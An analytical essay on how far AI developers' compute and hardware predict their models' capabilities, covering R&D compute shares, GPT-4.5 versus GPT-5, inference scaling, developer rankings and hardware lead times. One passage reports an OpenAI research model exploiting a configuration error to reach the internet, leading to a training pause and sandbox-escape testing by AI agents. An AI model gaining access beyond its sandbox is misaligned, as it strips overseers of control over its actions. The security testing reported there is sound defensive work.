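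GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of them, but its cost is very uncertain. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give nearly $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, and even the higher is less than a quarter of the R&D total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs:

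$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}.$$

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the cost of developing them. At all three companies, the final runs probably made up a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

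In 2024, R&D accounted for 74% of OpenAI's compute spending, and final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D, so about 7% of the total went to final runs ($0.74 \times 0.096 \approx 0.07$). OpenAI could have doubled the compute for those runs by moving a tenth of its R&D compute from experiments. Achieving the same increase by expanding its fleet at the 2024 rate would have taken six months.

Experiments also contribute to progress by helping developers find better algorithms. A small $f$ therefore weakens the link between a company's chips and the training compute of its next model, but not necessarily the link between its chips and its progress. Whitfill and colleagues' model includes both experiments and training, but it assumes that developers divide R&D compute between them in constant proportions.

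### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's two main releases of 2025 are the clearest case of a stronger model being trained with less compute. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI relied mainly on scale. *GPT 4.5*, a set of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and needed more compute than any one cluster had. OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters. It then charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices.

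OpenAI appears to have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

This doesn't show that scaling had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted benchmark scores to training compute for eight Llama 3 models and extended the line to GPT-4.5, assuming it had ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the line predicted, or better. Mertens and colleagues found a large shortfall, but using Epoch's much lower compute estimate in their equation removes more than half of it.

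The better explanation is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then post-train it to prepare it for use. From about September 2024, they began using much more reinforcement learning in post-training, on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. This makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers, which is how reasoning models learn to write out long chains of steps.

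According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. With new post-training methods, a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If the new methods make the $2 million more effective, $20 million of pre-training is enough, and the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

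OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it chose a smaller one for GPT-5 because reinforcement learning takes longer on a large model and needs many experiments and carefully designed problems. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and OpenAI was in a hurry. On this account, OpenAI was short of time, experimental compute and suitable problems, and more chips would have relieved only the shortage of compute.

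The model of compute and release dates in the previous section gives a measure of how misleading the training-compute figure would have been. GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute and came out about 0.44 years later. Starting from GPT-4.5's score, the predicted change is

$$4.0 \ln\tfrac{1}{6} + 7.1 \times 0.44 \approx -4.0 \text{ ECI points}.$$

The date trend alone predicts a gain of $13.1 \times 0.44 \approx 5.8$ points, but the actual gain was 12. Adding training compute to the forecast would have increased the error from about 6 points to 16. It would have increased the error even if Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is far too low, because the two forecasts agree only if GPT-5 used about twice as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

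The pair is an extreme case, however, and training compute in FLOP probably understates the hardware that GPT-5 needed. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, so the same number of operations can occupy more chips for longer. Denain and Wu therefore assume clearly lower utilisation for reinforcement learning.

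### Compute spent while answering

Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and neither training compute nor the R&D share includes this compute. For a model with $N$ active parameters, writing $n$ tokens takes roughly $2Nn$ operations, ignoring the extra operations needed to handle a long text. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations for a 100-token answer. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about $2 \times 10^{15}$, or one second of an H100 at peak speed. The same model may then solve problems that it would otherwise fail.

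Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish two ways to spend this compute. A model can reason for longer in a single attempt, or it can make several attempts and keep one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer. Getting the full gain requires a way to recognise the correct answer, such as a test suite for code. Without one, the model can choose its most common answer, but this helps less when most attempts are wrong.

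Other researchers had observed that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the compute used to produce an answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derived the same pattern from a simplified model that treats reasoning as a search through a network of skills. Under this pattern, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute, so improving accuracy through longer reasoning quickly becomes expensive.

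Before comparing two benchmark scores, a forecaster therefore has to know how much compute the model was allowed to use in each test. Forecasters also have more reason to count the compute used to serve customers. A developer that moves chips from research to serving customers may train its next model more slowly, but it can also let its current model work longer on each question.

### Hooker's objection to compute as a proxy

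The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the general argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before the first reasoning models appeared. The paper criticises laws that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to be reliable. Smaller models often overtake much larger ones within a year or so. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. Developers also improve performance with techniques used after pre-training, or while a model is answering, that add little or nothing to the total training compute.

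GPT-5 fits this argument well, but Hooker's objection is strongest against the training compute of single models. A developer's total compute in use includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, experiments and generating long answers. When small models overtake older large ones because algorithms have improved steadily, a forecast based on dates already reflects much of the gain.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training

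In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, although it had the hardware to continue, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its defences, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models. Anthropic announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

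Neither pause would have changed an estimate of compute in use, because Epoch counts idle chips. The pauses probably had little direct effect on progress. Progress over eleven days at the usual pace is about 0.4 ECI points, and OpenAI's researchers could presumably do other work in the meantime. A six-month pause would reduce progress by about 6.5 points if progress stopped entirely, and hardware figures would not reflect it.

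Longer restrictions are now a serious policy proposal. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a report in August on what that could involve. In its version, companies would respond to evidence of severe risk by moving compute from automated AI research to safety work, new applications and serving customers. Their chips would keep running and their fleets could keep growing, but frontier capabilities would improve more slowly. If governments adopted such a policy, past correlations between fleet size and capability would predict later progress poorly.

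### Proposals to publish how companies divide their compute

IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, other post-training, other R&D (such as generating training data and designing experiments) and commercial use. A forecaster could use these figures to calculate R&D compute directly and to see whether a larger stock of chips had led to larger training runs.

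Readers of the breakdown would also need to know how much each use adds to capability. IFP notes that outsiders still have a poor understanding of how more reinforcement learning affects capability. It therefore asks companies to publish general findings as well, including scaling laws for reinforcement learning and how much each factor contributed to recent progress. It also asks what fraction of experimental compute is used for experiments designed by AI systems.

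IFP recommends that companies do this voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to information about managing risk. It hopes that employees will press their leaders to publish, and that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum will make publishing a norm. It notes that OpenAI published the details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. On commercial secrecy, IFP argues that most leading developers already know the industry-wide facts, and that the public interest in each company's activities outweighs the harm from revealing them.

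There is little reason so far to expect much from voluntary disclosure. The best evidence on how developers allocate compute comes from the share listings of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, which required the companies to describe their costs to investors, and from OpenAI documents that journalists obtained. Companies that volunteer a breakdown can also choose their own categories. OpenAI's accounts separate "training" from "research" compute, and Epoch had to combine them because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes the two. Common definitions would therefore be very useful even without a legal duty to report.

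### The reply from total compute

Defenders of hardware figures can accept all of this and answer that shares have limits. A developer can't devote more than 100% of its compute to research, while the total can keep growing for years. In logarithms,

$$\Delta \ln R = \Delta \ln K + \Delta \ln r.$$

Suppose the share of a developer's compute used for R&D fell from 75% to 25%, a larger change than either OpenAI or Anthropic has shown. The developer would then have a third as much R&D compute as it would have had at the old share. If total compute kept quadrupling every year, growth would make up the loss in under ten months. Over five years, total compute would grow about a thousandfold, and no plausible change in the R&D share could offset more than a small part of that growth.

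This reply works for comparisons over many years, or between developers with very different amounts of compute. It helps little in forecasting one developer's progress next year, because only departures from the trend are useful for that. The changes in R&D share at OpenAI and Anthropic were larger than OpenAI's departure from its trend in total compute.

The share of R&D spending that goes to final training runs might still be stable enough for prediction if it returns to a usual level. Denain and Wu found that this share was less than half at three companies, even though OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax. But their figures cover only one period for each company, so they can't show whether a company's share stays the same over time.

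OpenAI's record suggests that a larger fleet doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally larger training runs. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The dates don't match exactly, but OpenAI's flagship training runs clearly grew less than its fleet. Epoch also found limited growth beyond OpenAI, with most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 using less than three times its training compute.

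Epoch expects this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers can increase the compute for reasoning-related post-training tenfold every four months. If that compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months. Further increases would then raise the cost of the whole run and require many more chips. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it warned that shortages of good data or of suitable problems for reinforcement learning could prevent this. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the prediction is hard to check because the company no longer publishes its models' training compute.

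GPT-5 also looks less exceptional when compared with OpenAI's total R&D compute spending, which press-reported projections put at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. A forecaster who followed training compute would have expected a weaker model, but following total spending would at least have led them to expect improvement.

Because fleets grew faster than training runs for years, developers also have room to make their runs larger. OpenAI could now enlarge a run much faster than it can add chips, by giving the run a larger share of its fleet. Someone who tracks OpenAI's hardware can tell that it could do this, but not when it will.

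## Whether developers with more hardware later had better models

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers had in use at the end of 2025. The table lists those estimates with the ECI score of each developer's best released model. Scores change between editions of the index, so all the scores here come from the edition Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Best ECI, end of 2025 | Best ECI, 30 June 2026 | Best ECI, 13 August 2026 |
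|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 155.1 | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153.1 | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 133.0 | 152.6 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 146.9 | 152.1 | 156.2 |

The last column is dated seven and a half months after the compute estimates. A nine-month comparison would extend to the end of September, but this edition includes no model released after 13 August.

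Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It runs from −1, when one ordering reverses the other, to 1, when they match:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a developer's two ranks and $n$ is the number of developers. OpenAI ranked first in compute and second in score at the end of June. Google DeepMind ranked second and third, and Anthropic ranked third and first. Meta and SpaceXAI were fourth and fifth in both. The squared differences add up to $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$, so

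$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7.$$

By mid-August SpaceXAI had passed Meta, and the correlation was 0.6.

With only five developers, a rank correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence. If their order were random, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders), and one of 0.9 or more would occur 4% of the time (5 of 120). Only a nearly perfect match would therefore pass the usual 5% test of significance.

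### How fragile the ranking is

The compute ranking is uncertain because the intervals around the estimates for adjacent developers overlap, and Epoch AI is especially unsure about Google DeepMind and Meta. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, there is about a 40% chance that Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, a 20% chance that Anthropic had more than Google DeepMind, and a 30% chance that Meta had more than Anthropic. Swapping one adjacent pair in the ranking could lower the June correlation to 0.4 (Anthropic and Meta) or raise it to 0.9 (Google DeepMind and Anthropic).

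The top of the score ranking is also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the interval around each score is about six points wide. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI had OpenAI's model ahead by 0.3 points. Swapping only those two in the ranking raises the correlation from 0.7 to 0.9. Moving the cut-off back to 8 June, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5, has the same effect.

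Later editions could change the ranking again. By November 2026, Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.6* gave the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 152, about two points higher than in September. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was still at 153 in the same table.

Google's position depends partly on what it chose to release. Its best score in August came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller, faster models. Someone looking only at released models can't tell whether a developer is behind or between large releases.

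### Did compute predict better than the scores already known?

A forecaster at the end of 2025 could also have ranked developers by their scores at the time. That ranking correlates 0.6 with the June scores and 0.7 with the August scores, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 for the compute ranking. The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and SpaceXAI. The compute ranking put Meta ahead, and Meta scored half a point higher than SpaceXAI in June but one point lower in August.

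Compute was a much worse predictor of which developers would improve most. Between the end of 2025 and the end of June, Meta gained 19.5 points, Anthropic 12.5, OpenAI 6.6, SpaceXAI 5.2 and Google DeepMind 1.5. The correlation between compute and these gains is −0.2. Meta started furthest behind, but excluding it only raises the correlation to zero.

Ranks also don't show how large the gaps are. If training runs grow in proportion to compute in use, the Llama slope from the earlier sections (4.0 ECI points per unit of log compute) converts each developer's compute into an expected gap behind OpenAI.

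| Developer | Compute relative to OpenAI's | Expected ECI gap behind OpenAI | Gap at the end of 2025 | Gap on 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic | 68% | 1.5 | 5.1 | −0.8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 57% | 2.2 | 22.0 | 9.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 35% | 4.2 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

The differences in compute are too small to explain most of the gaps. Even with the steepest slope considered earlier, 8.7 points, Google DeepMind would have been less than a point behind OpenAI, but it was seven points behind.

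Combining compute figures with the old gaps predicted the June gaps only slightly better than a simple rule that used no hardware data. Assuming that the old gaps would persist gave an average error of 6.3 points, and forecasting the gaps from compute gave 5.3. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the error to 4.1, but halving every old gap gave 4.2. Developers that were far behind tended to catch up, and the compute figures helped mainly because they implied small gaps for everyone.

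### Earlier years and other measures

The same comparison for earlier years provides little evidence. For the end of 2023, Epoch AI has an estimate only for OpenAI, so developers can't be ranked. For the end of 2024, its figure for Google DeepMind relies on a guess about the laboratory's share of Google's chips. Its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are firmer, at about 386,000 and 209,000 H100e, which implies a lead of 2.5 points for OpenAI. OpenAI was 4.5 points ahead six months later and 3.1 points ahead after nine. The hardware figures predicted the order correctly and the size of the lead roughly, but with only two developers, a random guess would get the order right half the time.

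Using a different test of capability can reverse the order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives March 2026 ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Among these four developers, the correlation between compute and rating is −0.8. But the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model only about 53% of the time. The four were nearly tied, so their order carries little information.

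Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of models, found that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on both its general index and its index of coding agents. Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable on the general index and 60% as much on the coding index. OpenAI had more hardware but did not score higher on either index, though it arguably offered customers more for a given price.

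### Anthropic

Anthropic is the main counterexample to the claim that the developer with the most compute will have the best model. A forecaster relying on the compute each developer was using would have expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind OpenAI through 2026. Relying on the hardware each developer owned would have been far more misleading, since Anthropic owns almost no chips.

Differences in how the two companies used their compute may explain part of the result. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025. Anthropic's share, counting internal use, was at least 51% in the first half of that year and at least 66% a year later. If Anthropic's share at the end of 2025 was between those two figures, Anthropic had roughly 70% to 90% as much R&D compute as OpenAI. The expected gap then falls to between 0.4 and 1.4 points, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

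Anthropic was also catching up in compute. Epoch estimates that it had 54% as much as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later. That change should have narrowed the gap in scores by about 0.9 points, but Anthropic gained 5.3 points, going from 4.5 behind in June 2025 to 0.8 ahead in June 2026.

Whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in compute depends on which estimate one trusts. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's reported cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, so a forecaster who relied on spending would have seen no reason for the gap to close.

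Epoch AI cites some outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If these forecasts are right, hardware would give no reason to expect either company to lead the other in 2027.

### Meta

Meta announced that it would have 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024, about 1.6 times what OpenAI turned out to have in use at that date. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also scored 129.0 in July 2024, one point below the best model then available. A forecaster relying on the announcement would have expected Meta to catch up with the leaders in 2025 and perhaps pass them.

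Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.0. Epoch AI's trend for the best models was then at about 145, so Meta was some ten months behind. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 14 points higher than Maverick. DeepSeek's V3, released more than three months earlier, scored the same as Maverick.

If half of Meta's 600,000 H100e ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements, 300,000 would remain. Based on the Llama slope, Meta would then be expected to trail OpenAI by about one point, so even this generous correction leaves nearly all of the gap unexplained.

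The type of model explains more of Maverick's 12-point shortfall against the trend. Maverick was not a reasoning model, and the best models without reasoning at around that time, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, scored between 137 and 138. Maverick's gap to those models accounts for about a third of the shortfall, and the rest reflects how much reasoning had improved other developers' models. More chips of the kind Meta had announced would not have closed that second part of the gap unless Meta had also adopted the new methods for training reasoning models.

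Meta's later progress was more consistent with its hardware holdings. At the end of 2025, its best score was still Maverick's, 22 points behind OpenAI's. The scores alone gave little reason to expect a quick recovery, but Epoch AI's estimate that Meta had one million H100e suggested that it had the means to compete. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6, which was still about seven points below the trend, or half a year behind.

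It is unclear from Meta's recovery whether chips or researchers mattered more, because in 2025 the company both offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. This uncertainty matters less for prediction, since a company that spends heavily on one is likely to spend heavily on the other.

### xAI

For about a year, xAI fitted the view that more hardware leads to better models more closely than any other developer. In December 2024, three months after it switched on the first 100,000 chips of Colossus, its best model, Grok-2, scored 12 points below OpenAI's o1. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 146.9, only 0.6 points below the best model. Anyone who had noticed how quickly xAI was adding chips would have expected it to catch up, which would have been hard to predict from its earlier scores.

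xAI did not take the lead that a forecaster might have expected next, even though it kept building and its two main sites reached about 550,000 H100e by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Grok 4.20 was four points behind the best model, and by June the gap had grown to more than ten. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers by then, so hardware did predict that it would trail, but its earlier growth would have suggested a much smaller gap.

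Grok 4's training run was also unusually large, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by an Epoch AI estimate that Epoch labels speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later, scored 3 points higher, and used about an eighth as much training compute, according to another speculative estimate. xAI seems to have used its chips for a much larger run than OpenAI's and still got a lower-scoring model.

Based on the Llama slope, renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026 would lower SpaceXAI's score by about 2.4 points and raise Anthropic's by about 0.8. SpaceXAI instead narrowed its gap to the leader from more than ten points to about six when it released Grok 4.6 in August.

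This is a weak test of the forecast because SpaceXAI probably began work on that model before the rental. Epoch AI also reported in May that the company was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, which would more than make up for the loss. A forecaster would need to know which chips SpaceXAI still controlled at each stage.

### DeepSeek

People often cite DeepSeek as evidence that hardware hardly matters. In its December 2024 technical report, the company said it had trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. OpenAI had about 190 times as many H100 equivalents in use. A forecaster who assumed the cluster was all of DeepSeek's compute would have expected V3 to be about 21 points behind OpenAI's best model. It was 9.6 points behind, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reduced the gap to three points a month later.

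That forecast compares the cluster DeepSeek used for one final training run with OpenAI's whole fleet. Final runs use only a small part of a developer's compute, so the cluster's size is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had.

Training compute gives a fairer comparison. The equation from the earlier sections adds 4.0 points for each unit of log training compute and 7.1 points for each year. Starting from GPT-4's score of 126.2, it gives these predictions:

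| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 131.5 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 155.3 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 147.8 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 139.1 | 146.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 145.2 | 149.2 |

V3 used less than a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4 but scored about seven points higher. It came out 21 months later, and better algorithms would have been expected to make up for the smaller training run in that time. In this case, the release date alone predicts V3's score as well as compute adjusted for better algorithms does. Epoch AI's trend for the best models without reasoning, which it fitted afterwards, was at 134.4 when V3 came out.

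Training compute predicts scores less well in the later rows. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek V3.2 and scored only 0.4 points higher, although it came out nearly five months earlier. The predicted lead was 16 points. Part of the error may come from the estimate of Grok 4's compute, which is speculative, but if xAI had used a tenth as much, the predicted lead would still be about seven points.

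DeepSeek has come close to the frontier with small training runs but has not led it, and its scores may also overstate how close it is. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* cites some evidence that developers of open models, which anyone can download, tune them to particular benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. DeepSeek's models are open. Epoch AI finds that the best open models of 2026 have been eight points behind the best closed ones on average.

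### Whether a compute lead should widen or narrow the gap

All of these comparisons cover a year or two. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) concluded that if one developer kept increasing its spending over a longer period and another never did, the gap between the two developers' models would first grow and then shrink.

Their argument starts from a scaling law for loss:

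$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0.$$

Here $C$ is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips, and $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. They set $\alpha$ at 0.155. The poorer developer always spends $1,000 on training. Its effective compute still grows about 3.9-fold a year, because chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms 2.8 times as efficient. The richer developer benefits from the same improvements and also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. If both start with effective compute $C_0$, the gap in loss after $t$ years is

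$$\Delta L = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left[3.9^{-\alpha t} - 14^{-\alpha t}\right].$$

The gap is zero at the start and grows while the richer developer pulls ahead. But both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually closes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the largest gap:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln 3.6}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln 14}{\ln 3.9}\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ years}.$$

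Year zero is when the poorer developer's budget was enough to train one of the best models of its day. With an older estimate of the scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap is largest after about ten years instead.

Gundlach and colleagues got a similar result when they modelled a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of loss. When a task requires several correct answers in a row, the richer developer's advantage lasts longer. Two benchmarks built from the same questions could therefore produce different estimates of when a lead will disappear, which matters because of the recent shift towards testing models on long tasks.

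Their evidence from real models is mixed. They found that the gap between the best MMLU-Pro score overall and the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply. When they compared the best models with small ones, using parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap was constant or growing. The comparison by price is closer to what a customer cares about, but it is weaker evidence of the effect of hardware, because a wealthy developer can use its large fleet to produce a cheap model.

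Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion also assumes that developers keep training on the same kind of data. They were unsure whether it would hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or on text that other models generate. Those methods have since become central to frontier training, so the assumption is now the weakest part of the argument.

All three researchers returned to the problem a year later with two others. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showed that the answer depends on how one measures capability. They call a measure $P$ "meek" if, for any two growth rates $b > a > 1$,

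$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\big[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\big] = 0,$$

and "mighty" if the gap never closes. They assume that scores never fall as compute rises. Any measure with an upper limit is then meek, because both developers eventually approach the same limit. A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, which is extremely slow.

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they are meek. The ECI is mighty because it has no maximum and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. METR's time horizon is also mighty if it grows as a power of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues found for the Llama and Qwen models.

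The same underlying improvement can look meek or mighty depending on how someone reports it. Suppose a model's chance of error at each step of a task is $\epsilon$. Its accuracy on a single step is $1 - \epsilon$, which approaches 100% and then barely changes. If a task has $n$ steps and the model has to get all of them right, the longest task it completes with probability $q$ has about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\epsilon}$$

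steps. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% raises the accuracy of a step by only one percentage point, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. On the usual scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues calculate, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. A software engineer who checks an AI's work every hour may stop noticing the difference between a rich developer's model and a poor one's. An engineer who wants to leave it running for a week will keep noticing.

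OpenAI had about 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Suppose it kept exactly that lead while both fleets grew, and that nothing else differed between the companies. The results above then imply three different futures for the gap between their models:

| Measure | Effect of a constant 1.46-fold lead in compute |
|---|---|
| Loss | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| ECI | The gap stays at about 1.5 points |
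| Time horizon | OpenAI's stays about 19% longer, so the gap in hours grows |

With a 19% advantage, OpenAI's model would manage tasks 11 minutes longer when Anthropic's horizon was one hour, and three hours longer when Anthropic's was 16 hours. A forecast that the gap would close and a forecast that it would widen could therefore both be right, if the first measured the gap as a percentage and the second measured it in hours.

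These results concern the long run and help little in predicting the next year. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a gap on a meek measure rises before it falls, and that convergence can take a long time. They also assume that improvements in algorithms reach every developer. If a leading developer keeps its discoveries secret, the others catch up more slowly. Where only first place matters, as in a contest for a single contract, even a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal.

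For a forecast of the next year, a benchmark's difficulty matters more than how scores on it behave in the long run. If both developers' models score near zero or near 100%, even a large lead in compute makes little difference to their scores. The same lead produces the largest gap when the models score somewhere in the middle, and models now move through that range within a year or two.

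## Whether hardware figures arrive early enough to warn

Before a developer can release a larger model, it has to order chips, find or build a data centre, install the chips and train on them. This can take more than a year, so an outsider who learned of the order could expect the model well before its release. The warning that a hardware figure gives is

$$W = L - D,$$

where $L$ is the time from when new capacity starts running to the release of a model trained on it, and $D$ is the time from when the capacity starts running to when the figure becomes public. If $D$ is longer than $L$, the figure comes out after the model. For an announced plan $D$ is negative, so the warning is longer than $L$, provided the plan comes true.

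### From order to release

Anthropic buys its main capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and Friar wrote that OpenAI must make its commitments years in advance. Larger orders take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent up to a few thousand chips almost immediately but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands. A new data centre takes one to two years, or two to three if it is very large and has its own power plant. At around $300 billion of investment, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Lead times grow by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in compute, so the largest build-outs should give the most notice.

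Construction times vary widely. The large sites that Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to start operating, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* gives a median for data centres of about 18 months from land clearing to completion, based on analysis by the satellite-analysis company SynMax. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days.

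Hardware installation has become faster. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it. Epoch AI notes that by late 2025 the company needed only weeks. But Epoch AI also finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

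The last step, from the end of training to release, has the least evidence. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Developers rarely publish when a training run ended, so it is unclear whether seven months is still typical.

| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | usually 1 to 3.6 years; 122 days for Colossus |
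| Installing delivered chips | about 3 months in early 2025, weeks by the end of that year |
| Final training run | 3 to 5.5 months assumed for GPT-4.5; rarely worth more than 9 |
| End of training to public release | 7 months for GPT-4 |

Adding these durations together would overstate the total, because developers order chips while the building is still under construction. A developer that already has a building would take about 10 to 19 months to go from ordering chips to releasing a model, depending on the length of the training run and how long it holds the model back. Its own staff can use the model while it is held back, so a forecaster worried about what a developer might do with a new model internally has less warning than one concerned with its public release.

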